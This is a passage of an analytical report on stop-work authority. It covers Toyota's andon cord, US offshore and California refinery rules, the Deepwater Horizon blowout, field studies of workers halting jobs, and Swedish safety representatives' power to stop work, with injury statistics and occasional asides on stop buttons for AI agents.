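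Some car workers still describe pressure not to stop the line. For Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message*, Graban read about 60 anonymous reviews by employees of three Ford plants, most from the past two years. In December 2025, a worker in Louisville wrote that only numbers mattered and "The line doesn't stop." In June 2026, another in Michigan wrote that the plant would do "whatever to keep that line running". Graban warns that the sample is too small and unsystematic to establish anything about how the plants operate.

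He also found a 2019 review from Hino, a truck maker that Toyota then controlled, whose author complained that team leaders were usually filling in at understaffed stations. Such understaffing could defeat an andon even if nobody is hostile to the people who use it. If nobody is free to come, either every call turns into a stop or managers tell workers not to call.

When workers let a fault pass instead of stopping the line for a minute or two, it can lead to a much longer stop later. In July 2024 Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of the carmaker Stellantis, told analysts that too many of its American vehicles needed repairs after assembly, and named the Sterling Heights plant, which builds the Ram 1500 pickup. He said that when the repair backlog gets bad enough, the company has to stop the main plant to clear it.

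### Pulls, faults and injuries

Convis took the gradual fall in NUMMI's pulls as a measure of improving quality, while Graban takes Dearborn's two pulls a week as a sign that workers had stopped reporting problems. Both could be right, because the number of pulls depends on both how many problems there are and how willing workers are to signal them. Distinguishing these explanations requires a second measure, such as the number of faults that inspectors find in finished cars. If faults fall along with pulls, the line is improving, but if only pulls fall, workers have probably stopped reporting problems. The gap between Georgetown and Dearborn is hard to explain without a difference in willingness, since Ford's new plant is very unlikely to have had only a thousandth as many problems as Toyota's.

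Pull counts are much poorer evidence about injuries. Most pulls concern parts, tools or lack of time, and workers can gradually injure their backs while building cars without defects. Briefly stopping the line also does little to fix a badly designed job. *Ergonomics, Employee Involvement, and the Toyota Production System* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) reports that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, cited NUMMI in 1993 for paying too little attention to ergonomics when it introduced a new model. NUMMI's workers already had the cord at the time. Silva had complained to Adler that managers rotated people through exhausting jobs to avoid changing the jobs, and that workers strained their backs as a result.

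### From the worker to the customer

The worker the BBC watched at Georgetown pulled the cord because a seatbelt fitting on a Camry was not screwed in properly. She was in no danger herself, but she protected the car's future buyer, who had no cord to pull and no way of knowing about the fault.

Amazon has extended the idea to customer service, where staff can withdraw a product from sale when complaints suggest that something is wrong with it. Customers provide the evidence, but an employee decides. The employee can compare complaints and ignore obvious pranks, which a stop button on the product's web page could not do. Other products stay on sale, but a mistaken withdrawal still hurts the seller, often an outside firm, and the employee who made it bears none of that loss. The seller's competitors therefore have a motive to send false complaints, a risk that hardly arises on an assembly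 line.

St. Paul's Hospital in Saskatoon, Canada, went further by including outsiders, though it gave them only an escalation right. Since March 2014, patients, relatives, visitors and staff have been able to call an internal number at any hour to report a safety concern. Maura Davies, then chief executive of the regional health authority, described the scheme in a comment on Lean Blog and credited Toyota as one of its models. A manager, director or vice-president must respond to each call. For the most serious concerns, the hospital immediately alerts the chief executive and the chair of the board, and only the chair can close the file. The people running the ward therefore cannot dismiss such a complaint by themselves, whereas NUMMI's group leaders could dismiss a worker's concern by pulling the cord a second time. Davies wrote that reports had more than doubled, but she did not separate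 staff reports from public ones or give figures on harm to patients.

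## Field studies: stop-work authority in dangerous industries

Under stop-work authority, a worker who suspects danger may have to halt a whole job, sometimes another crew's, without a team leader coming to help, whereas a Toyota worker who pulls the andon cord gets help within seconds and the line usually keeps moving. In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) note that stop-work policies are now common in high-risk industries and that regulators often recommend them, but that few researchers have studied what it is like to stop a job.

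### Refusing, recommending and ordering

The narrowest legal form of stop-work authority is the right to refuse one's own task. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall, Secretary of Labor* (1980) concerned a factory in Marion, Ohio, where a wire-mesh screen hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that fell from overhead conveyors. Maintenance workers climbed onto the screen to clear it. Several had fallen partly through, and in June 1974 one fell to his death. Twelve days later a foreman told Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell to work on an old section of the screen, apparently against the company's own order to stay off it. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

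The Labor Department had proposed a $600 penalty for the fatal fall. The Court unanimously upheld the regulation that protected the workers, but the regulation's conditions are strict. The worker must act in good faith, and a reasonable person would have to see a real danger of death or serious injury. There must be too little time to get the danger removed through the regulator, and the worker must, where possible, have asked the employer to fix it. A worker who refuses a task can lose the job if a court later finds the refusal unreasonable.

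When Congress wrote the workplace safety law in 1970, it refused to let even government inspectors shut down a plant without going to court. Representative Daniels dropped the shutdown power from his own bill. He said business groups feared it would be abused, though he conceded that there was "no documentation for this fear".

The offshore rule, which regulators added in April 2013 after the blowout on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, goes much further. Its text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, gives everyone on an offshore facility the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone who is told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure that it stops in an orderly and safe way. A cook who smells gas can therefore stop the work without knowing how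 to secure a well. Work resumes when the person with "ultimate work authority" over the facility decides that there is no danger or that it has passed, and someone must record that decision in writing. The person who makes the decision is probably also responsible for the schedule, as NUMMI's group leaders were, but the written record makes it harder to restart the job without finding out why it stopped.

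California's refinery rule lets any employee recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator can order one. The rule also covers contractors' employees, according to the text that the California Department of Industrial Relations publishes. Any of these workers may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. The employer has to document both recommendations and shutdowns, so there is a record if an operator ignores a warning. Workers can also report hazards anonymously, and the employer must answer written reports within 30 days, which is too slow for urgent hazards such as leaks.

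The Richmond fire that prompted the rule endangered 19 workers and led about 15,000 residents to seek medical attention, according to *Refinery and chemical plants* (California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, 2026). The rule gave the residents no power to order or recommend a shutdown.

Even the workers' version is under dispute. The oil industry sued over the refinery rules in 2019, and in 2024 the state settled by agreeing to propose changes to them. The changes the committee lists concern definitions, hazard analysis and how employees take part in safety reviews. The United Steelworkers feared that the state would weaken the rules more broadly, so it sponsored SB 966, a bill to write the existing text, including the stop-work clause, into statute. The union told the committee that the rule lets employees shut down a process when they see dangerous conditions,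 but the rule gives that power only to the qualified operator. In LAist's *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules*, Nick Plurkowski, one of the union's local leaders, complained that the industry needs a regulation to establish that workers may refuse a task that could kill them. The industry objected that the bill would override the settlement. The bill went to the inactive file on 31 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026).

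### An authority that nobody used

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had stop-work authority on 20 April 2010, when the Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven men and releasing almost five million barrels of oil. The rig's owner, Transocean, had a policy that gave each employee "the obligation to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident from occurring". In *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*, Bromwich (2011), who headed the US offshore safety regulator, told Congress that federal investigators had found several reasons the crew could have stopped work, and that no one on board did so that day.

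The best opportunity came early in the evening, when the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well would hold back the oil and gas. The pressure in two connected pipes differed, which should have alerted them to a problem with either the cement or the test. They discussed it, ran a second test and watched one of the pipes for 30 minutes without seeing any flow. They then attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", a theory that later proved unfounded, and at about 7:45 p.m. decided that the well had passed. Oil and gas were soon flowing into the well, but the crew did not detect this until 9:42, seven minutes before the first explosion.

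They had noticed the anomaly but explained it away, so they saw no danger that justified stopping. Other warning signs may never have reached them. BP, which was in charge of the well, had not told Transocean how its late changes to the plan increased the risk. EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety* reports that all three companies had stop-work programmes, but investigators found no evidence that the crew knew of the multiple anomalies. Even when many people hold a stop right, it is of little use if each has only fragments of the evidence.

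Fear is a competing explanation. In a survey of Transocean crew a month before the blowout, 46% felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to Safety News Alert's *Report on BP spill*. Those respondents were not necessarily afraid themselves, but the result suggests that the policy's promise had not convinced everyone. There was also financial pressure, since the well was more than $58 million over budget. On the day of the blowout, a contractor suggested an extra cleaning run because he doubted that a planned measurement would otherwise succeed. BP's wells team leader replied, "How does this get us to sector leadership?"

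The two explanations call for different remedies. If the crew did not understand the danger, they needed better information and training, and stronger protection from retaliation would have changed little that evening. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, was divided. In its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), the board judged that the offshore rules did not adequately protect workers from retaliation, and recommended stronger safeguards and stop-work powers for elected representatives. Whether fear had helped cause the blowout then became one of the main points of dispute, according to ISHN's *Deepwater Horizon*. The board voted 3–1 in November 2017 to withdraw the recommendations (Barab, 2017, *CSB withdraws Deepwater Horizon worker participation recommendations*). It still called stop-work authority "vital", but decided that it had probably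 addressed the recommendation on representatives to the wrong recipient (Chemical Safety Board, 2017).

There is stronger evidence that the crew misunderstood the pressure test than that they were afraid to stop work, because the record of the test shows what they believed. But fear could have contributed to the misunderstanding, since people who expect trouble for stopping a late and expensive job have a reason to accept a reassuring theory about a strange reading.

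### Crews that stop every day

Accident investigations start from cases where nobody stopped the work, so they can't show how often workers do stop. For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping depends on the circumstances of the job as well as on a worker's willingness. Havinga and colleagues, summarising the results, mention fear of other people's reactions, disagreement about the risk, job security, and whether others see the worker as credible. Support from managers and teammates made stopping easier. Focus groups are good at bringing out such reasons, but participants may be guarded in front of colleagues and may best remember the dramatic cases.

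Havinga and colleagues observed the work directly in a three-month study of a water utility. One of them rode along with six maintenance crews, totaling ten operators, who repaired burst mains, leaking pipes and broken hydrants. The crews worked near traffic and with heavy machinery, and sometimes with sewage or asbestos. The researchers counted a stop-work decision whenever a crew decided not to finish a job at the assigned time and with the usual crew, or considered not finishing it that way.

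By that measure, crews stopped often. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, sometimes after only looking at the site. On more than half the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job. They usually gave the job back to the dispatchers with a note of what it needed, such as a bigger crew or different tools. Nobody asked them to defend the decision, and new operators learned when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade. One operator dismissed "zero harm" as a motto but said that people took you seriously if you stopped because you didn't feel safe.

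The definition of stopping is very broad. It includes crews that left a long repair for the next shift or waited until after dinner to cut off the neighbourhood's water. The figure of almost half therefore doesn't measure how often crews stopped because of danger. It does show that people stop readily when they lose little by it, as the threshold model predicts. In the volunteer's dilemma, people have a reason to leave the stop to others who are present, but at the utility other crews made stopping easier because they could take over the work.

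Written instructions had much less effect. Crews had to complete safety checklists before hazardous tasks, and all but one crew mentioned items they considered impossible to satisfy. They ticked these items, crossed them or left them blank, and then did the work in much the same way. Stopping seemed pointless, because the next crew would have the same tools and face the same requirement. The researcher saw only one checklist requirement lead to a stop, at a leak inside a railway corridor, where the crew needed a rail observer. The operator remembered the requirement without opening the checklist, and the dispatchers could do something about it.

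Crews were less willing to stop when customers had no water or when stopping would leave an open hole in the street. If an urgent job had no replacement crew, they carried on. This is reassuring about brittleness, since the people who could stop work considered who would suffer if they did. It also means that the authority was weakest when the utility was short of staff, which may be when tired crews most need it.

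The study has limits that matter to anyone who wants to copy the utility. Supervisors chose which teams the researcher visited and may have picked ones that worked well. The crews were stopping their own jobs, not challenging another crew or a manager. The study also did not compare injuries, so it cannot show whether the handovers made anyone safer. It does refute the claim that stopping is always a hard and unusual decision, because stopping was routine at this utility.

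### Quiet warnings and silent witnesses

For *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Greenshields (2017) interviewed six employees in safety-critical industries in western Canada. They indicated that formal stops led to bureaucracy and possibly a reprimand. Workers prevented accidents mainly through casual remarks, such as telling a colleague that he was standing in the wrong place.

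Six interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. If one worker in five had a good experience of formal schemes, a random sample of six would include none of those workers about a quarter of the time. Still, the finding matters when counting stops, because a site with few formal stops may have workers who stay silent, or workers who warn each other dozens of times a day and never fill in a form.

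Informal warnings also depend on people being close enough to speak and knowing each other well enough to take a warning kindly. Scott Shambaugh could not informally warn MJ Rathbun's owner because he did not know who the owner was. Outsiders may have only a formal route.

A larger survey suggests that many workers would not give even a quiet warning. The RAD Group, a consulting firm in Texas, polled 2,600 workers in 14 countries. Nearly all had a stop-work policy at work, but Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* reports that more than 60% expected to keep quiet if they saw a danger. Some feared being punished or ostracised. Others knew that if their department slowed down, another would have to speed up. The firm's director of training also blamed the bystander effect, in which each worker assumes that someone else will deal with the problem.

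The 60% figure is hard to weigh because the firm sells advice on such problems and the workers were predicting their own behaviour, not reporting what they had done. The contrast with the water utility may also come from the question asked, since intervening in someone else's work is harder than handing back your own.

Suppose the figure is right, and five workers who see the same danger each have a 60% chance of staying silent. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%. But workers on the same crew have the same supervisor and hear the same stories about who got into trouble. If silence depends entirely on the crew, so that nobody speaks in 60% of crews and everybody does in the rest, the chance is 60% however many people see the danger. Real crews are presumably somewhere in between. Giving the authority to more people in a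 frightened crew would therefore probably achieve little, while giving it to one person from outside the crew might make a large difference.

### Who gets the blame

Havinga and colleagues warn that policies letting every worker stop the job often create an obligation to stop it, and give employers a way to hold workers accountable after an accident for not having done so. Many employers have workers sign a pledge. Havinga and colleagues base the point about accountability on a 2015 newspaper article from Egypt about a fallen crane, which is better evidence that blame can shift than of how often it does.

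The wording of the rules partly supports the concern. Transocean's policy described stopping work as an obligation, and the US offshore rule gives personnel the "responsibility and authority" to stop work, while California's clause mentions only authority. The Chemical Safety Board devoted a section of its Macondo report to how stop-work authority affects workers' liability.

Eric Bertolet, a corporate safety manager quoted by Safety+Health, tells workers "If you see it, you own it" to encourage them to step in even when the job is not theirs. But he also warns that stop-work authority can be "an inappropriate shift of responsibility", because employers should not be providing unsafe work in the first place. An investigator could quote the first remark to blame a worker, whose lawyer could quote the second in response.

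Shifting the blame to workers changes both their incentives and the operator's. The operator in the earlier example bore a fifth of the harm and waited until the danger reached 5%. If a stop-work policy lets it pass half of its share to the workers who failed to act, it will wait until 10%, so a right meant to improve safety would make the operator less careful.

Workers would have more reason to stop. Someone who stands to lose 50,000 in an accident, and expects retaliation worth 5,000 for stopping, also waits until the chance of an accident reaches 10%. A penalty of 50,000 for failing to stop before an accident would lower that to 5%. But an employer can penalise workers only for dangers it can show they knew about, which gives them a reason not to look closely or put their doubts in writing. On the Deepwater Horizon, the signs of danger were readings that people had to discuss and interpret,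 so this reluctance could have made things worse.

Defenders reply that workers could cite a written policy as their reason for stopping, and Weber and colleagues did find this, according to Havinga and colleagues. That probably helps a junior worker facing an impatient supervisor, because invoking a rule is less personal than accusing someone of recklessness. It does not answer the worry about blame, though, because a policy that protects workers who stop can also be used to blame those who carry on.

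Employers could keep most of the benefit by giving workers the authority to stop work without a duty to do so, and promising not to discipline anyone for failing to use it. They could still punish a worker who deliberately created the danger. Separating authority from duty would matter even more for outsiders. If an AI company gave the public a stop button, it might later argue that the people its agent harmed should have pressed the button, even though they never agreed to monitor the agent and might not have known it was running.

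### Whether the policy alone prevents accidents

None of this fieldwork shows that adopting a stop-work policy reduces accidents. Weber, Havinga, Greenshields and their colleagues set out to explain how people stop work, and did not compare accident rates with and without a policy. The nearest evidence in the paper by Havinga and colleagues is about training. Assertiveness courses have made people more willing to challenge their superiors in exercises, but researchers have not found that crew resource management, the aviation training many of these courses come from, improves safety in aviation or elsewhere.

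The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows that a stop-work policy is not enough to prevent an accident, but one disaster is weak evidence about the average effect of such policies. Accident reports leave out the rigs where someone stopped the job and no accident followed. The companies that stop jobs most readily may also have better equipment and more staff, so a low injury rate there would not prove that the stops caused it.

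It would be hard to isolate the effect of the offshore stop-work rule by comparing injuries before and after it. BP, Transocean and Halliburton had stop-work programmes before the law required them. The April 2013 amendments also introduced requirements on who is in charge of a facility, how employees take part in safety planning and how they report unsafe conditions, and any of these could have contributed to a fall in injuries.

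A single company would also need many years of data to tell whether a stop-work policy reduces injuries. Suppose it has 1,000 workers and 30 injuries a year, and the policy prevents a fifth of them, which would be a very good result. Injuries would fall to 24, but a count of 30 typically varies by five or six from year to year by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the company would need about 12 years of records from before the policy and 12 from after it, with nothing else changing. Blowouts are so much rarer than ordinary injuries that no single company could tell from its own record whether the policy prevents them.

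## Law and injury statistics: safety representatives who can halt work

A single company rarely has enough injuries to show whether a stop right works, but a national law covers millions of jobs. Sweden gives safety representatives the right to stop work. Before restarting the work, an employer that disagrees with a stop has to persuade the representative or get a decision from a government agency, the Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket).

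### How a Swedish stop works

Under Chapter 6, Section 7 of the Government of Sweden's *Work Environment Act (1977:1160)*, a safety representative may suspend a task that puts an employee's life or health in immediate and serious danger if the employer, when asked, does not fix the problem immediately. The threshold is lower for people who work alone, whose work the representative may stop if safety requires it. The representative may also halt work that an employer continues despite a binding ban.

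Arbetsmiljöverket's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* sets out the steps. The representative tells the employer, aloud or in writing, that work has stopped and why, and keeps a written record. If the employer agrees that the danger is serious and immediate, the two sides fix the problem and work resumes once the representative agrees that it is safe. In that case, nobody has to tell Arbetsmiljöverket. An employer who disagrees calls the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same day or the next, though it sometimes decides by telephone. It then either bans the work or lets it resume at once. Either side has three weeks to appeal to an administrative court.

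A form from the paper workers' union, Pappers (2024), has space for the representative to note when the stop began, what would remedy the danger, and whether management had a chance to respond beforehand. A manager signs to confirm receipt. According to the form, the stop holds even if the employer offers to do the task personally.

This procedure handles restart authority better than most of the arrangements so far. At NUMMI, group leaders could restart the line themselves, and offshore, the person in charge of the facility decides. In Sweden, work can restart with the representative's consent, but the employer can also get a decision from someone who neither runs the workplace nor stopped the work.

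However, Section 7 applies only when the danger threatens a worker, including an agency worker. It does not cover treatment that endangers only patients or a leak that threatens only the neighbours, so outsiders benefit from the power only when the same hazard also threatens somebody at work. Representatives elected by students cannot order a stop, although the Act treats students as employees for many other purposes.

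Section 6a of the Act also lets a representative demand improvements when there is no emergency. The employer must confirm the request immediately and answer it without delay. If it doesn't, the representative can take the request to the authority, which must consider issuing an order or a ban. Any employee who discovers a serious and immediate danger must report it, and owes no compensation for work left undone while waiting for instructions.

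### Representatives from outside the workplace

Workplaces with five or more regular employees must have at least one representative. The local union normally appoints the representative if it has a collective agreement with the employer, and otherwise the employees do. Giving the job to a named person should weaken the volunteer's dilemma, because colleagues who notice a danger know whom to tell, and the representative knows that nobody else is likely to deal with it.

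Sweden has about 1,500 regional safety representatives, who come from outside the workplaces they visit. Their wages do not depend on the firm whose work they halt, so they are the closest Swedish equivalent to an outsider with a stop right. But they may visit only workplaces that have no safety committee and where the union has at least one member (Daver 2026, *IF Metall backar om portade skyddsombud*). Unions want access to every workplace where they have a collective agreement. Three government inquiries since 2007 have supported this change, and the most recent, in 2022, concluded that the regional system was cost-effective. Parliament has repeatedly voted the change down. In November 2026 the metalworkers' union, IF Metall, dropped the demand from its wage bargaining for the time being and said it would look into getting the law changed instead.

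The employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, instead wants to replace the regional representatives with independent advisers who would encourage safety work in smaller firms. The dispute is partly about whom the outsider should answer to. A union appointee has a reason to press the workers' case and so is less likely to let dangerous work continue, but an employer will more readily suspect a union appointee of pursuing the union's other aims.

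### Counting the stops

The authority hears about a stop only when an employer disputes it. Arbetsmiljöverket gives the figures in its annual report for 2025, along with the number of requests under Section 6a:

| Year | Stops that employers disputed | Inspections after those stops | Requests under Section 6a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 62 | 606 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 | 485 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 | 523 |
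| 2024 | 76 | 31 | 424 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 | 469 |

That makes 484 disputed stops in five years, or about 97 a year. *Över 1 000 strider om skyddsombudsstopp* (Aktuellt i Politiken, 2026) reports that employers have asked the authority to lift a stop more than 1,000 times. At the recent rate, that many requests would take about ten years.

These numbers are small compared with the number of people who hold the power. Sweden has about 96,000 safety representatives, according to figures from unions and a newspaper survey in Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024). Each year, about one in 1,000 of them orders a stop that the employer contests. In the earlier example of 200 people with a stop button, each person made a false stop on one day in 1,000. At that rate, Swedish representatives would make about 96 false stops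 a day, which is roughly the number of stops that employers dispute in a year.

The authority's tables do not record how many of the disputed stops it upheld, so the number that were justified is unknown. In many cases it gets the two sides to agree on a solution and never issues a decision. Even if every disputed stop were false, the rate would be very low. The main reservation is that nobody counts the stops that employers accept, and some of those may be false too. An employer who thinks a representative is mistaken may still prefer a cheap repair to a visit from an inspector.

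Most of the disputes arise outside factories. Health and social care accounted for 36 of the 112 cases in 2025, education for 19 and transport for 12. The most common reasons were threats and violence, followed by or alongside problems with the indoor environment. These dangers are harder to judge than a missing machine guard. A teacher who has received a threat may be in serious danger or in none, and an inspector who arrives the next day can't measure the threat the way they could measure a gas leak.

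Representatives make about five Section 6a requests for every disputed stop. They appear to save stops for emergencies and use the slower requests for other problems, as the law intends. A workable escalation right may be one reason the stop right leads to so few disputes.

### Signs of missed stops

Low use can also mean that representatives fail to stop dangerous work. In 2025 employers notified the authority of about 24,500 deaths, serious injuries and serious near misses, more than 200 for each disputed stop. A stop could not have prevented many of these, because an assault or a fall may give no warning. But if someone recognised the danger in time in even one in 50 of these cases, there were almost 500 chances to stop work, several times the number of disputed stops.

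According to Wrangborg (2025), 21% of representatives surveyed in the transport workers' union reported risks of serious or even fatal accidents in their area, and another 48% said such risks existed to some extent. A fifth did not get the time they needed for the role. A union has an interest in publishing such results, and a risk of serious accidents is not necessarily an immediate danger. Still, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that representatives rarely stop work because they rarely have cause to.

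The authority also commissioned focus groups with 54 people from unions and employers' organisations. Union participants said representatives were harder to recruit because people feared falling out with managers and colleagues, and because those in insecure jobs might not get another contract if they were seen as "troublesome". Employers' participants also mentioned possible conflicts, but thought most representatives had enough time for the role. The organisations chose who took part, so the groups are better evidence of each side's position than of how common the problems are.

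### Protection and its price

A representative is not liable for any loss that results from a stop under Section 7. Without this rule hardly anyone could afford to use the power, because a day's lost production at a large plant can exceed a worker's lifetime savings. The section also contains no penalty for misuse. A court might decide that the section, and therefore the exemption, does not cover a stop made purely to win a pay dispute, but the ordinary check on a bad stop is the authority's power to lift it within a day or so.

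The Act also forbids employers and colleagues to hinder representatives, and forbids employers to give them worse conditions because of the role. Anyone who breaks these rules must pay damages, which can cover more than financial loss.

Enforcing the protection can be expensive, as a dispute at the pharmaceutical wholesaler Tamro has shown. Eight representatives wanted the names of employees from whom the company had demanded a doctor's certificate unusually early. The company refused, and the union sued it for hindering the representatives. Lund (2026) reports in *AD* that the Labour Court ruled for the company in October 2026, with three of its seven members dissenting. The court held that representatives have no right to act for individual employees without their consent, and so did not need the names.

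The union had asked for 200,000 kronor in damages and instead has to pay more than 660,000 in legal costs. On those sums alone, a union would need to be about 77% sure of winning for such a case to be worth bringing. Unions also sue to settle a principle, so they are more willing to sue than this calculation suggests, but a lone worker or a member of the public would have neither that reason nor a legal fund.

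The ruling was about access to information, not the power to stop work. It matters here because a danger may be visible only in records about particular people, such as a rota that leaves one exhausted nurse on every night shift. A representative who can stop the work but cannot see those records may never learn that there is a reason to stop it.

### Review by an outsider

A fast decision by an outside authority limits the damage from a false or malicious stop, but only if the authority usually gets it right. A disputed decision can last for weeks, as one did at the Serafen care home in Stockholm. On 7 April 2020, when it was unclear which protective equipment care workers needed against Covid-19, the authority banned close care of residents with confirmed or suspected infection, under threat of a 100,000-kronor fine. The city appealed. According to JO, Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman,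 on 30 April the administrative court annulled the ban without deciding what counted as adequate equipment, and the authority then appealed.

Suppose the authority takes one day to decide, and a court takes another 23 days to correct a mistake, as at Serafen. If the authority wrongly upholds one false stop in ten, the average false stop lasts 1 + 0.1 × 23 = 3.3 days. Halving the time to the first decision would save half a day, while halving the authority's error rate would save 1.15 days. A faster first decision helps, but beyond a certain point the money is better spent on inspectors who understand the work, or on a quicker appeal.

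Slow appeals are also a problem when a stop is justified. An inspector who wrongly lifts the stop exposes workers to the danger immediately, and an appeal three weeks later may come after an accident. The Swedish rule keeps work halted only until the authority has decided, so it does not protect workers if that decision is wrong.

Serafen also raises the question of who takes part in the review. The residents depended on the care that the authority banned, and they could be left without help to eat or wash if the home found no other way to provide it. The only parties to the procedure are the employer and the representative. Either might speak for the residents when it suits them, but neither has a duty to.

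### Norway, Australia and Britain

Norway's rule closely resembles Sweden's. Under section 6-3 of its Working Environment Act, a representative may halt work that puts employees' lives or health in immediate danger, if nobody can avert the danger at once by other means. The halt lasts until the Labour Inspection Authority decides whether work may continue, and the representative is not liable for the employer's losses. The Norwegian Act adds an explicit limit, allowing representatives to halt only as much work as they consider necessary to avert the danger. For example, a representative worried about one crane should stop that crane, not the whole building site.

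Most Australian states and territories have adopted a model Work Health and Safety Act that lets an elected health and safety representative direct members of their own work group to stop unsafe work. The representative must have a reasonable concern about a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard, must normally consult the employer first, and must have completed approved training. Either side can ask for an inspector to help settle the matter. A court or tribunal can disqualify a representative who has used the powers for an improper purpose, a sanction that the Swedish stop clause lacks.

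The training requirement is a sensible way to reduce false stops, but an employer who delays the training also delays the power. The direction has a narrower reach as well, because it goes to the workers in one group. It tells people to stop working and does not in terms order the employer to switch anything off. For a machine that runs unattended, the difference could be decisive. (The Swedish Act also refers to "work", so a representative who objects to a computer system would have to halt what people do with it.)

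In 2014, Queensland's parliament removed the representatives' power to direct workers to stop work, and a new government restored it in 2015. The 2014 government had accused unions of misusing safety powers in industrial disputes, especially in construction. Unions replied that removing the power would leave workers exposed to hazards while they waited for an inspector.

Regulations from 1977 allow British safety representatives to investigate hazards, inspect the workplace and demand a safety committee, but representatives cannot order work to stop. Individual employees have some protection from dismissal and other penalties if they leave work because they reasonably believe they face serious and imminent danger. This protection covers only the person who leaves, as does the right to refuse in *Whirlpool*.

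| | Who can halt the work? | How does a disputed stop end? | What limits misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Any safety representative | The authority decides, normally after an inspection within a day or so | Quick review |
| Norway | Any safety representative | The labour inspectorate decides | Review, and a duty to halt no more than necessary |
| Australia (model Act) | A trained representative, for their own work group | Talks, with an inspector's help if either side asks | Training, prior consultation and possible disqualification |
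| Britain | No representative; individuals may leave danger | Usually a tribunal claim, after the event | Not applicable to representatives |

### Injuries where workers have representatives

Safety representatives in British workplaces have no power to stop work. Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, used a 1990 national survey to compare injury rates in manufacturing plants with different safety arrangements. Plants with joint committees where unions appointed all the employee members averaged 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees a year than plants where management alone decided on safety. For a plant with 200 employees, that is about one fewer injury a year.

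In *Trade Unions, Institutional Mediation and Industrial Safety*, Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2007) reanalysed the 1990 data and reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. They found a less clear ranking of arrangements, but having at least some committee members chosen by unions still looked better than having none. In *Workplace Risk, Establishment Size and Union Density*, Fenn and Ashby (2004) used the 1998 wave of the survey and found that workplaces with a larger share of union members reported more injuries and illness.

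Two kinds of bias could produce that contradiction. One is that workers in dangerous jobs have more reason to join a union. Suppose a trade would have 12.5 injuries per 1,000 workers without representatives, and representatives prevent a fifth of them, which lowers the rate to 10. If safer trades without unions also have a rate of 10, representatives will appear to make no difference in a simple comparison.

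Differences in reporting bias the comparison further. Suppose a unionized plant has 8 injuries per 1,000 workers and an otherwise identical plant without a union has 10. If workers at the unionized plant report 90% of their injuries, and workers at the other plant report only 60% because they are more afraid of trouble, the recorded rates will be 7.2 and 6, and the safer plant will look 20% more dangerous. Statistical controls for industry and size reduce the first problem but do little to correct for underreporting.

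Morantz (2013) addressed the reporting problem in *Coal Mine Safety*, a study of underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. She focused on deaths and on traumatic injuries such as amputations and fractures, which are hard to hide. Unionised mines had roughly 15% to 30% fewer traumatic injuries and 30% to 80% fewer deaths than comparable non-union mines. The range for deaths is wide because deaths are rare. Unionised mines had higher recorded rates of minor injuries and of all injuries combined, as one would expect if their miners reported more.

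Morantz's study is the best of the older ones, though it can't rule out that the mines that kept a union into the 1990s differed in other ways. It also comes closer than the British work to testing a stop power. The United Mine Workers' national contract required the employer to withdraw miners from an area if the mine's safety committee judged the danger imminent and recommended withdrawal. Committee members who closed an area arbitrarily could lose their seats. But these miners also had trained safety officers, someone to accompany government inspectors, and protection against dismissal, and Morantz measured the combined effect of all these provisions.

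Newer research better accounts for the fact that unions tend to form in dangerous workplaces. *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* (Sojourner and Yang, 2022) compared American workplaces where a union had narrowly won a vote with those where it had narrowly lost, which should be alike in most other respects. Winning led to more government inspections, more inspections with a workers' representative present, and higher penalties. *Labor Unions and Occupational Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) followed manufacturing plants before and after union elections. Accident rates were fairly stable before the elections and fell afterwards. Neither study examined a legal power to halt work, and the first suggests that unions improve safety in a different way, by bringing in inspectors.

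Union representation may also protect people who are not workers. Dean, McCallum and colleagues (2022) compared American nursing homes during the pandemic in *Resident Mortality And Worker Infection Rates From COVID-19 Lower In Union Than Nonunion US Nursing Homes, 2020–21*. Residents' death rates from Covid-19 were about 11% lower in unionised homes, and workers' infection rates were about 7% lower. The comparison adjusts for differences between the homes, but unions do not choose homes at random. If the effect is real, residents benefited from representatives they had not chosen, probably because the same infections threatened both residents and staff. The study provides little evidence about cases where the interests of workers and outsiders conflict.

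### The share that stops could explain

None of these studies isolates the effect of the power to stop work, and the Swedish figures suggest why injury statistics may never do so. Even on the very generous assumption that each of the 112 disputed stops in 2025 prevented one serious event, the stops reduced the number of such events employers reported from about 24,600 to 24,500, or by less than half of 1%. Ordinary changes from year to year are far larger, and reports rose by more than 2,000 between 2024 and 2025.

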